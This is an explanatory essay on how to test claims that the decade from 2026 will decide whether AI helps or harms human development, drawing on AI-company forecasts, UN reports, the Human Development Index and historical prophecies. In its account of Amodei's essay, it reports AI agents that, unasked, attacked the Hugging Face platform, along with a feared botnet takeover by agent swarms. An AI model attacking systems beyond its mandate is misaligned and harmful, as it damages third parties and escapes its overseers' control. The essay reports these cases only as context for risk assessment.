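# How to assess claims that one decade will decide whether AI helps or harms human development

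## What decisive-decade claims say and who makes them

A decisive-decade claim is a public statement that choices or events within a named period of about ten years will determine what happens long afterward. Such claims about artificial intelligence (AI) have become common since 2024. Chief executives and researchers at AI companies make them, as do philanthropists and people who work in or near the United Nations. Some expect cures and abundance, others mass unemployment or human extinction. Many think that either could happen and that people alive now will soon decide which.

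The original statements are less alike than their headlines. One speaker predicts when a machine will arrive, another gives a deadline for a decision, and several estimate the probability that everyone dies. Some don't name a decade. An assessor who combines these statements into a single claim will be testing one that none of the speakers made.

### Forecasts, deadlines and odds

In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a forecast about technology: "Before the decade is out, we will have built superintelligence." Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the most capable people at nearly all cognitive work. It is easy to confuse with two other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ, so a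 date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This term describes AI's effects, which can come years after the abilities that make them possible.

Aschenbrenner places superintelligence in the 2020s, but he expects the 2030s to be "at least as eventful" and the world to be utterly transformed by the end of that decade. He presents his story as the most likely of a wide range of possibilities and admits that he has almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

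Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves. Aschenbrenner's forecast fails if the machine does not arrive, but Kaplan's deadline can also fail because people may let AI take over its own training little by little, years before 2030, without ever deciding to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since described something close to that. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He added that this process, recursive self-improvement, was starting across the industry.

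In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave several time frames for different claims but named no decisive decade. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. He worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had in mind an incident in which OpenAI's agents, unasked, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He also argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spent the time on safety. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. He calls the present "this most treacherous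 stretch of the journey" and gives no date for its end.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens by saying that three people had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only one of them, Jacob Coxon, had given that time frame. On 8 September Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), agreed and put his own figure at ">10% within the next decade". That period runs to 2036, about six years beyond Coxon's. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, added that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", but gave no end date.

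People also drop qualifications when they repeat a figure. Hubinger had written that the risk from existing models was "low", as MyJoyOnline reported, and that he worried about AI that might soon be able to improve itself. A columnist in The Jakarta Post repeated the 10% figure on 1 October but left out the remark about existing models.

Later estimates were higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay published on 3 October, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but he gave no time period in that sentence. On 28 November, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reported on an article that the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic had posted on X. The headline's "risk to humanity" is loose wording, because the summary under it lists threats to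 human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods, and a 50% chance of one of these is very different from a 50% chance of another.

Converting such figures to yearly rates shows how far apart they can be. If we assume, only for comparison, that the danger is the same every year, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% over ten years comes to at least about 1% a year. A 50% chance by the end of 2030, counted from late November 2026, comes to about 16% a year, or 20% if "by 2030" means by the first day of that year. Irving's 50% can't be converted to a yearly rate. The real danger is surely uneven, as Hubinger's remark about existing models implies, but it is still a mistake to treat these three numbers as estimates of the same thing.

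### Choices without a decade

Philanthropists and development officials worry more about who gains and who loses. Bill Gates (2026), in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, published on 26 August, wrote that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he thinks the course AI takes depends on what people do, or fail to do, right now.

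Gates also gives timescales beyond "now". He expects AI to affect law, customer service, software and manufacturing over a decade, whereas the move from farm to office work took generations, according to Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates's 5,784-Word Warning on AI*. In a podcast interview released on 22 October, he warned of serious harm to jobs and digital security within two or three years and said the whole transition would take about 20 years, according to El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft cofounder*. These timescales are reasonably consistent, with early choices followed by a decade of disruption and a longer period of adjustment, but they don't amount to a claim that everything will be settled by 2030.

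*People, Power, and AI*, a June 2026 white paper by Claire Melamed and Paul Ladd, comes closer to setting a deadline. It says that whether AI improves or undermines human lives will depend on institutional choices and political priorities "over the next few years". Melamed is a vice president of the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, and Ladd is a director at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but the paper presents their own views, not those of either organization. They describe two futures, "breakthrough" and "breakdown", and ask whether governments will act on each of four issues: inequality, democratic control of public services, trust in information, and AI's demand for energy and minerals.

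Melamed and Ladd deliberately exclude extinction, autonomous weapons and biological attacks from their paper, so their claim and Hubinger's do not support each other. They acknowledge that the evidence on AI's effects is incomplete and that those effects vary by country, sector and income. They argue for urgency because AI is spreading quickly, which leaves institutions less time to adapt, and because countries that adopt it late may become locked into systems built by others. Lock-in generally means that some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Dependence on a foreign cloud provider is at most a mild form of it, and the difference matters when judging how much of the future the next few years could settle.

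The title of the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, emphasizes choice and doesn't mention a decade. Pedro Conceição, who directs the office that produces the report, accepts in *Envisioning the human development opportunity of AI* that AI may leave poorer countries further behind and that employers may use it against workers. He argues that policy will determine whether this happens, rather than anything in the technology itself. He cites findings that AI helps the least experienced call-centre staff most and the most experienced hardly at all, so it can spread expertise as well as replace it. In a UNDP survey of 21 countries, four in ten respondents expected AI both to automate parts of their work and to help them do it.

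Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, made the point more forcefully in September 2025. In the university's *AI: A Ladder To Progress Or A Trap Of Division?*, he wrote that the outcome depends on the choices people make "right now", and that the world must close the gap in access to AI "before it permanently hardens the global development divide". He gave no date for this deadline, so no observation in any particular year could show it to be wrong.

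### What human development means

Conceição and Marwala use "human development" in a technical sense, to mean the widening of people's real freedoms and capabilities. These are what people are able to do and be, as distinct from how much their country produces. UNDP has published its reports for more than three decades to shift attention from gross domestic product to these freedoms and capabilities.

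Freedom is hard to measure, so UNDP also publishes a much simpler number, the Human Development Index (HDI). It runs from 0 to 1 and combines three components, each of them scaled between a fixed minimum and maximum:

- Health: life expectancy at birth, where 20 years scores 0 and 85 years scores 1.
- Education: the average of two scores, one for the years of schooling a child can expect (out of 18) and one for the years that adults have had (out of 15).
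- Income: the logarithm of gross national income per person, adjusted for prices, where $100 scores 0 and $75,000 scores 1.

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three, that is, the cube root of their product:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

An invented country has a life expectancy of 65, expected schooling of 10.8 years, adult schooling of 6 years and an income of $5,000 per person. Its health score is (65 − 20)/(85 − 20) = 0.692. Its education score is the average of 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.5. Its income score is ln(5,000/100)/ln(75,000/100) = 0.591. Its HDI is the cube root of the product of these scores, 0.589. UNDP classes countries below 0.550 as low and those at 0.800 or above as "very high". Because the scores are multiplied, a poor score in one component lowers the whole index. Because income is measured on a logarithmic scale, doubling it adds as much to a poor country's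 income score as to a middle-income country's. If AI doubled this country's income and changed nothing else, its HDI would rise from 0.589 to 0.622, about a sixth of the way to "very high".

The HDI is useful for assessing claims like Gates's, because if AI is a great equaliser, it should narrow the gap between the low and very high HDI groups, which Conceição reports is still growing. The index is nearly useless for claims like Hubinger's, because it records how people already live and doesn't measure danger, so it could rise every year until a catastrophe. It also leaves out political liberty and who controls the technology, which are much of what Melamed and Ladd are concerned about.

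### The older idea behind the slogan

Long before the present AI companies existed, writers argued that humanity had reached a decisive period. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that civilisations discover science and quickly gain the means to destroy themselves. Some set limits and survive this "time of perils", and others perish. Amodei (2026) opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". Amodei's open borrowing shows that some of the present language comes from Sagan.

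The other famous phrase, "the hinge of history", comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) collects his statements. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive the danger if it used its growing powers wisely over the next few hundred years. After that, he thought, our descendants could spread through the galaxy, and no single disaster would wipe them out.

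Parfit was talking about centuries, and his reasons (new powers, a single planet, a long future at stake) don't single out any decade. MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that Parfit simply asserted the claim in his books and, in a 2015 talk, offered only one argument for it, about the safety of settling other planets.

MacAskill distinguishes two views that might support a hinge. On the time-of-perils view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall if humanity gets through. Both conditions are necessary because if the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and if it will be higher later, the later period matters more. On the value lock-in view, some technology will let whoever holds it fix their values for the rest of history. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI the chief candidate for such a technology. Even Bostrom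 gave human-level machine intelligence only a "fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century, with some chance of a much earlier or much later date. Claims about a decade rather than centuries are recent, and they rest on evidence about the pace of AI, with no support from Sagan or Parfit.

Because "important" is too vague to settle these claims, MacAskill replaced it with "influentialness", the expected good that one unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. By that measure, he judged it quite unlikely that ours is the most influential time of all, though he allowed that this century may be unusual.

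### The order of work

An assessor should first restate the claim so that its timing, its size, its persistence and the role of human choice can each be tested separately. The next step is to use earlier announcements of a decisive period to estimate a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the thing claimed happened. Honest people will disagree about which cases belong in this comparison set, called the reference class. The assessor can then use the base rate to set a prior, the probability of the claim before considering the evidence specific to it.

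Readers should consider the evidence on AI only after writing down a starting probability for the claim. That evidence covers three questions: how past forecasts for the 2020s have fared, how soon large effects are likely, and whether people could later undo what this decade does. This order guards against a common confusion, in which people argue about the evidence when they disagree only about the starting probability. Suppose that recent progress in AI is ten times more likely if some claim is true than if it is false, a ratio that statisticians call a Bayes factor. Two people who agree on that ratio can still reach very different conclusions, since someone who started at 1% should move to about 9%, and someone who started at 20% to about 71%.

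The assessor considers the speaker's motives and position late, just before deciding what to do, because an assessor who starts with the speaker will be tempted to look no further. A speaker's interest in spreading alarm or calm is a reason to discount their testimony, but not a measured result that others can check.

Judging the slogan simply "true" or "false" would discard most of this work. Aschenbrenner could be right about the machine even if the upheaval comes in the 2030s. Gates could be right that the next few years will be harsh for workers, and a later government could still repair much of the harm. Someone who accepts 10%, the low end of Hubinger's figure, must answer "probably not" when asked whether AI will kill everyone by 2036. A plain "no" would leave out the one-in-ten chance that it will, which is reason enough to act.

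## Restating the claim so that it can be tested

A claim that one decade will decide whether AI helps or harms human development combines four statements: a change will come within the decade (timing), it will be very large (size), its direction, helpful or harmful, will last (persistence), and people's choices during the decade will affect that direction (choice). All four must be true, so the whole claim can't be more probable than its least probable part.

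### How each part can fail

Suppose AI divides rich from poor as deeply as Gates fears, and the division lasts. Suppose also that laws could have prevented it, but that the upheaval and the laws both come in the 2040s. A claim that the years 2026 to 2035 will be decisive would then be wrong about the timing, although the same claim about the century would be true.

A change can also meet every condition except size. One morning in September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Parliament chose the change, it happened on schedule and it has lasted, but it did little to determine how Swedes would live.

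The Great Depression shows why a claim about lasting harm needs evidence of persistence. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of his August essay, Gates recalls that American unemployment was about 25% in 1933 and stayed in double digits for much of the next decade, then recovered as demand, investment and growth returned. Anyone who said in 1933 that the decade would permanently settle whether Americans could find work would have been right about the timing and size of the damage but wrong about how long it would last. Gates thinks that AI's effect on jobs, even if smaller, won't pass with an economic cycle, so he needs evidence that job losses will persist as well as evidence that they will occur.

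The choice condition fails when nobody can affect the outcome. MacAskill points out that people in 1600 did not know about the danger of asteroid collisions and could not have prevented one. If a huge asteroid had struck in 1605, that decade would have settled humanity's future without any human decision affecting the result.

In political science, Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* describes a similar idea, in which long periods of institutional stability are interrupted by brief phases when dramatic change is possible. Choices made in those phases have lasting effects because they close off alternatives and create institutions that reinforce themselves. An assessor can likewise ask anyone who says that AI's course will soon be fixed what would hold it in place afterward.

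### What "important" can mean

People call a period important because a lot changes in it, because later events depend on it, or because someone living then can do an unusual amount of good. MacAskill's "influentialness" measures only the last of these. It is the expected good from spending one unit of resources directly at a given time. "Expected" means that each possible result is weighted by its probability, and "directly" excludes resources invested to be spent later.

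MacAskill builds on a model by Philip Trammell, in which the good that a donor does depends on the amount spent, how quickly extra money loses its effect, and a scale factor for the opportunities of the time. With the standard economic formula for diminishing returns, this is

good = f × x^(1−η)/(1−η)

where x is the amount spent, η (any value other than 1) sets how fast returns diminish, and f is influentialness. If η is 0.5, a donor must spend four times as much to do twice as much good, whereas doubling f doubles the good at no extra cost.

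Influentialness also varies from person to person. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic, who lacks the opportunities that might make the present influential for others. It depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics, but didn't try, would count as highly influential by this definition.

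What people know at the time also matters. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's entire future but had no way of knowing it. He calls such a time "pivotal" but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into large amounts of expected good. Similarly, all four parts of a decisive-decade claim could be true of the present decade even if nobody knew which choices mattered or which way to choose.

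In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) argues that this definition is unclear in two places. One is whose probabilities to use to calculate the expected good. MacAskill says to use those of people assessing the matter today. But by our probabilities the hunter-gatherer could have done enormous good, since we know about the opportunity. The hunter-gatherer's ignorance would have hidden how much good was possible, but not reduced it. MacAskill's argument that people in 1600 had little influence because their moral beliefs were so bad has the same problem. Bad morals made them less likely to choose the best option, but they still could have chosen it, and the definition is about what people can do.

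Mogensen offers a repair, which he credits to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. We suppose that the people of the past had tried to do the most good. We use their beliefs to work out which action they would have chosen, then use ours to judge how much good it would have done. This gives the answer MacAskill wants in both cases, but makes the definition more complicated.

Mogensen's other objection, about the line between direct spending and investment, is harder to answer. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, so it adds nothing to a period's influentialness. Yet he suggests that people in 1600 may have had good opportunities to shape lasting values, for instance through religious institutions, and he counts those opportunities as direct spending. It is hard to see why persuading people to become altruists should be investment when persuading them to abolish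 judicial torture is not. Defining investment as anything done for the sake of the distant future would not solve the problem. MacAskill is writing for people who care mainly about the distant future, so nearly everything they do would count as investment, and the distinction would no longer help them choose between the two.

The word "influential" is also ambiguous. It could describe a time when direct spending does a lot of good, or a time when direct spending does much better than investing. Suppose a unit of money does 2 units of good if spent in one period and 1 if invested, while in a later period it does 10 either way. The later period is more influential on the first reading and the earlier one on the second. Mogensen thinks a donor needs the second reading, and he seems right, because a donor has to choose between spending and investing.

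Influentialness is therefore useful mainly to donors deciding when to give. It would be a poor way to test Kaplan's or Gates's claim, which is about what will happen to everyone and whether governments and companies can change it.

### The most important decade, or just a very important one

The strength of a claim also matters, because "the most important decade ever", "more important than the decades just after it" and "very important" are relevant to different decisions.

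Hardly any practical decision depends on whether a period is the most important ever. One commenter on *The Most Important Century*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asked what would change if this century were only the 17th most important. Nothing would change for a health minister or a regulator. The ranking could matter to a foundation able to preserve its money for many centuries, and it can help test some theories. MacAskill notes that if the first superintelligence will determine the whole future, as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued, its arrival is the most important event ever, so evidence against that ranking is evidence against their theory.

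The claim that a decade is more important than the decades just after it matters to anyone who could wait. MacAskill calculates that at a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the good that money does rises with its square root (η = 0.5), the larger sum does about 130 times as much good, so a donor should spend now only if the present is more than 130 times as influential as the time two centuries ahead. Over ten years, the same money grows about 1.6-fold and does about 1.3 times as much good, so the present needs to be only a little more than 1.3 times as influential to justify spending now. Regulators face a similar choice when they consider waiting for better evidence, although they earn no interest by waiting.

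The "very important" reading of the claim is relevant to how much attention AI should get compared with malaria, climate change or anything else. It isn't a reason to hurry, since the 2040s could be just as important.

Writers sometimes word a weak claim as a strong one. Holden Karnofsky explains his slogan in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. If people build AI this century that can automate the work of advancing science and technology, he thinks there is at least an even chance that this is the most important century for humans as they now are, because it would be their best opportunity to influence what comes after them. He gives at least 25% to the larger claim that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. But he says he chose the phrase mainly as a "wake-up call", and that his general idea could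 be right even if the phrase is wrong. When a slogan is used this way, an assessor should test the weaker claim and give the speaker no credit for the stronger one.

### Wordings that escape testing

The end date of "the next ten years" depends on when someone says it. In January 2026, the phrase refers to a period that ends in January 2036, but if a speaker repeats it every year, the end date moves back a year each time and never arrives. An assessor should record the end date when the speaker first makes the claim, and treat each repetition as a new claim that leaves the first one's end date unchanged.

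Some claims don't say when the window will close. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that the opportunity to establish effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely", which would be true whether it closed in 2027 or 2090. An event can replace the date if observers would recognise it. Gates tells leaders to act before unemployment rises sharply, and an assessor could make this testable by choosing an unemployment rate. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks there may be no such signal for government control of AI. The spread of AI hardware, better algorithms or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model could end governments' ability to restrain AI, and they might not know when they had passed the point of no return. He therefore recommends taking precautions now that impose little burden. An assessor should treat this as an argument for insurance,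 which can be good without a date, and weigh the burden of the precautions against the danger instead of scoring it as a forecast.

People also say "decide" when they have evidence only for "influence". If good policy gives AI an 80% chance of helping human development and bad policy gives it 60%, policy matters a great deal, but AI would probably help either way. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, a work on historical case studies, takes an 80% probability to mean that an event happens in 80% of possible cases. An assessor can then ask how much people's choices change the share of cases with good outcomes.

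A claim that AI will be either a blessing or a curse leaves out the likely case that it will be a blessing for some and a curse for others. Suppose AI raises the HDI by 0.02 for seven billion people and lowers it by 0.05 for the poorest billion. The world average rises by about 0.011 even though a billion people are worse off.

The hardest claims to test are those that no observation could contradict. For example, someone who warns of disaster can claim to have been right if it comes and to have prevented it if it doesn't. Words like "begin" and "some" can also make a claim hard to contradict. Gates expects "smart" robots to "begin to compete with people on some physical tasks" by the end of the decade, which is one of his few dated forecasts, but a single robot carrying bricks could make it true. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) does better by naming evidence for and against its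 rival views of AI. One of its tests is whether audits, incident reports and deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave "reliably reduce harms". That is the right kind of evidence, but the wording leaves open how large a reduction would count.

### Two statements rewritten

Kaplan's deadline for deciding whether AI may train itself needs a test that works even if people say no, because in that case no self-trained system will exist to prove him right. One version is:

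*By 31 December 2030, at least one developer will be able to make a leading AI model with AI systems doing all the research and training. If a developer does so before any government has set binding conditions, no government will have restored human approval of each training run by the end of 2040.*

Gates's choice between equaliser and injustice has no window, but the decade of disruption that he expects can supply one. His claim could become:

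*By 31 December 2036, the HDI gap between the low and very high groups will be at least a tenth narrower or wider than its trend from 2015 to 2025 would have made it. Countries that adopt a funded plan for the AI transition by the end of 2029 will have less inequality than similar countries that don't, and the difference will remain in 2046.*

| | Kaplan | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the speaker | 2030; AI training itself; a human decision | A decade of disruption; equality or injustice; the need to plan now |
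| Dates added | Last day of 2030; check in 2040 | Last day of 2036; plans by 2029; check in 2046 |
| Threshold added | AI does all the research and training | A change of one tenth in the HDI gap |
| Resolution criteria added | An outside auditor watches a trial on a smaller model; government records show whether approval returned | UNDP figures; a list of matched countries and a measure of inequality, both fixed in advance |
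| Meaning added | A missed deadline is hard to undo | Early plans cause a lasting difference |

The additions make up most of both statements, so if either statement fails, the assessor may have tested the additions rather than the speaker's belief. The best remedy is to ask the speaker to accept or change the additions. Gates also told Axios that "on the current course and speed" there was a "very high chance of a net negative outcome". To score that forecast, an assessor would have to add a probability and say which new laws would count as a change of course, because the forecast no longer applies if governments do what he asks.

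### The test claim

The later steps need a single claim that covers the hopes as well as the fears:

**Choices made from 2026 to 2035 will largely determine whether AI raises or lowers human development over the following fifty years.**

The window runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2035 and the following fifty years from 2036 to 2085. The claim counts as right only if it meets all four of these criteria:

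- Timing: by the end of 2035, AI does at least a quarter of the work, counted in hours, that people were paid to do in 2025, or an AI-caused catastrophe has killed at least 100 million people.
- Size: from 2036 to 2085, the world's average HDI is at least 0.05 higher or lower than it would have been if AI had stayed as it was at the end of 2025.
- Persistence: AI's effect on the HDI has the same direction in at least four of the five decades, including the last.
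- Choice: moving from a weak set of policies to a strong one during the window changes the probability that AI raises human development by at least 50 percentage points.

A change of 0.05 is large. The invented country described earlier, with an HDI of 0.589, would gain about that much if its income tripled from $5,000 to $15,000 per person and nothing else changed. If humanity dies out, every later year scores zero. The index's health and income scores are normally capped at 1, but for this test they can go higher. Otherwise, if AI helped people live to 100, the index would not count any gain in life expectancy beyond 85. Without the cap, a life expectancy of 100 would give a health score of 80/65, or 1.23. Assessors should also report the result for each of UNDP's four country groups, because the average can rise while one group's score falls.

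To apply the choice criterion, an assessor has to describe a strong and a weak set of policies in advance. The strong set might include licences for the most capable systems, outside inspection and funded access for poor countries, and the weak set would include none of these. Both sets must be ones that governments could realistically adopt, since comparing perfect government with deliberate sabotage would make almost any decade look decisive.

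No one can observe a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025, so a panel of forecasters would have to estimate what would happen in it, and their estimates of size and choice will be rough. The thresholds are also a matter of judgement. Another assessor could reasonably require 0.03 or 0.1, as long as they chose the figure before looking at the evidence.

The final answer would come in 2086, too late for anyone deciding now, so the test needs earlier checks. At the end of 2030, assessors can record the share of paid work done by AI and whether any government has successfully reversed a major AI policy. If AI's share is still below 5%, the claim's timing will look doubtful. A successful reversal would be evidence that later governments can undo what earlier ones chose.

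## Checking how earlier claims of a decisive period turned out

People have been announcing decisive periods for more than two thousand years, and many of their deadlines have passed. An assessor can compare the claim about 2026 to 2035 with that record, but should count carefully because failed prophecies are easy to remember.

### Choosing the comparison set

The assessor first has to decide which past claims belong in the reference class. A narrow class contains claims very like the one under test, but too few to estimate how often such claims come true. A wide class that took in every prophecy of the end times would supply plenty of cases, but predictions of the Second Coming based on scripture tell us little about forecasts extrapolated from the speed of computers. The assessor should write down the rule for inclusion before looking up any outcomes, because otherwise they will think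 of the cases that support what they already believe.

The table below uses fairly broad criteria. A claim qualifies if a named person or public body said before 2020 that an enormous change, or the last good chance to steer one, would come soon or by a stated date.

MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, one of the warring states of ancient China. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams began with the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended his "Law of Acceleration" to human thought. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber observed that each big breakthrough in computing seemed to come about twice as fast as the one before, and calculated when the next was due. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast appears in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted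 that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Window | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 240 BC | Li Si | Now | Qin can unify China; if it waits, nobody will ever manage it | Borne out in the main: Qin beat its last rival in 221 BC |
| 1787 | John Adams, later US president | The founding years | American institutions will last thousands of years and, if they start wrong, will recover only by accident | Unclear: the constitution survives, after a civil war and 27 amendments |
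| 1909 | Henry Adams | By 2025 | Technological progress will become "a straight line to infinity" | Not borne out |
| 1939 | Albert Einstein, in a letter drafted with Leo Szilard | The immediate future | A nuclear chain reaction is almost certain and could lead to extremely powerful bombs | Borne out: a reactor in 1942, bombs in 1945 |
| 1960 | Heinz von Foerster and two students | 13 November 2026 | World population will approach infinity unless people have fewer children | Not borne out |
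| 1960 | C. P. Snow, physicist and novelist | Ten years | Unless governments restrict nuclear arms, some of the bombs will certainly go off | Not borne out |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | Twenty years | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | Not borne out |
| 1968 | Paul Ehrlich | The 1970s and 1980s | Hundreds of millions will starve whatever anyone does | Not borne out |
| 1969 | U Thant, UN secretary-general | Ten years | Without a global partnership on arms, environment, population and development, these problems will pass beyond control | Not borne out: no such partnership formed, yet arsenals later shrank and population growth slowed |
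| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, computer scientist | 2005 to 2030 | Superhuman intelligence will arrive and end the human era | Unclear: the window is open |
| 2006 | Schmidhuber | By 2015 | The next radical change in computing will come, then faster ones until 2030–2040 | Unclear: he set no test for "radical" |
| 2011 | Australia's Climate Commission | 2011 to 2020 | Decisions up to 2020 will determine how severe a climate later generations face | Unclear |

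Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Vinge's 1993 paper also said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A sceptic can say that this prediction failed in 2023, while a defender can point to his range, which runs to the end of 2030. The Climate Commission's *The Critical Decade* says "determine" where the evidence supports only "influence". Global carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2019 than in 2011, so the decade did make later warming worse, but how much warming our grandchildren get still depends heavily on what people do after 2020.

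The table omits one well-known use of the phrase because the claim is too recent to judge. In October 2022, the US government's National Security Strategy called the years ahead a "decisive decade", chiefly for US competition with China.

### Von Foerster's curve

Von Foerster's prediction deserves a closer look because it rested on data, and for a long time it did well. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster, a cybernetics expert at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot assumed that humans are different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at keeping its members alive. In their model, the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the number of people, N:

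growth rate = a × N^(1/k), with k close to 1

A population that grows at a fixed rate doubles at regular intervals and never reaches infinity. If the rate itself rises with the population, the solution is different:

N = K/(T − t)^k

Here t is the date and T is the moment when N becomes infinite. The team used 24 estimates of world population from the past 2,000 years, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The best fit gave k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and T = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. Under this formula, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until T, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. There would be 179 billion people one year before T and about 60 trillion one day before it.

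The curve matched the historical estimates to within about 7%, and the authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, and Napoleon to within 30. All of these margins measure how precisely the data fix the date if the curve continues to hold, and they leave out the chance that it doesn't.

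The forecast held up well at first against its sceptics. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus, found that von Foerster's kind of growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections" in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population began to fall behind the forecast only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The formula gives about 5.5 billion people for that year, close to the actual figure, but 10.9 billion for 2010, when the world had about 7 billion. There are now around 8.3 billion people, and UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported that 13 November passed without incident.

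The model assumed that larger populations grow faster, but this stopped being true thirty years before the forecast failed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. Under the model, the annual growth rate should have been 0.99 divided by the years left until doomsday, or about 1.5% in 1960 and 2.9% in 1993. It was actually about 2% in the 1960s and had dropped to roughly 1.5% by 1993. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the model predicted, the total population stayed above the curve long after the growth rate had begun to fall. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1987 would have concluded that doomsday was coming early, while the growth rate would have shown them that growth was no longer speeding up as the population rose.

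Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He calculates that an observer in 200 BC who extrapolated from the Neolithic period would have expected today's population by the year 1000. When a claim about a decisive decade depends on a trend, the assessor should therefore find out what drives the trend and check that driver separately.

Von Foerster may not have meant the claim seriously. The date was his birthday, he had trained as a magician, and he never wrote about population again. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, an essay based partly on von Foerster's archive, MacEachern asks whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. The archive shows that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one critical letter, then had to rewrite it when he learned just before publication that the letter was a joke. A strict assessor could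 exclude von Foerster's claim from the reference class as a possible joke, but it seems worth counting because so many people took it seriously. Textbooks quoted the equation at face value for decades, and a chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963.

### Li Si's one moment

MacAskill cites Li Si for the opposite purpose, as an example of salience bias, the tendency to notice the importance of events around us more easily than that of distant ones. Li Si told his king that Qin could destroy the feudal lords in one stroke, and that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". If the king let it pass, Li Si warned, the lords would recover and ally against Qin, and then nobody, however virtuous, could annex their lands.

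This was an excellent forecast of what Qin could do. A very large change did come soon. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six rivals, and its king became the first emperor of a unified China.

Li Si's warning that there would be only one chance to unify China held up less well. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 207 BC and rebels restored the old kingdoms, so the rivals did recover. But Liu Bang reunited the country by 202 BC and founded the Han dynasty, whose emperors ruled for most of the next four centuries. Perhaps Qin's conquest had made his task easier by breaking the old ruling families and imposing a common script and administration, in which case the first unification was the decisive one. Or perhaps the Chinese states were ripe for conquest and someone would have united them anyway. Nobody can tell which, because we can't observe what would have happened without Li Si.

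The example supports MacAskill's case against the superlative, because nothing shows that this moment mattered more than any other in 10,000 ages. But Li Si's claim, despite its excited language, is one of the best forecasts in the table if it is read as saying that the next few years would matter enormously for how China was governed.

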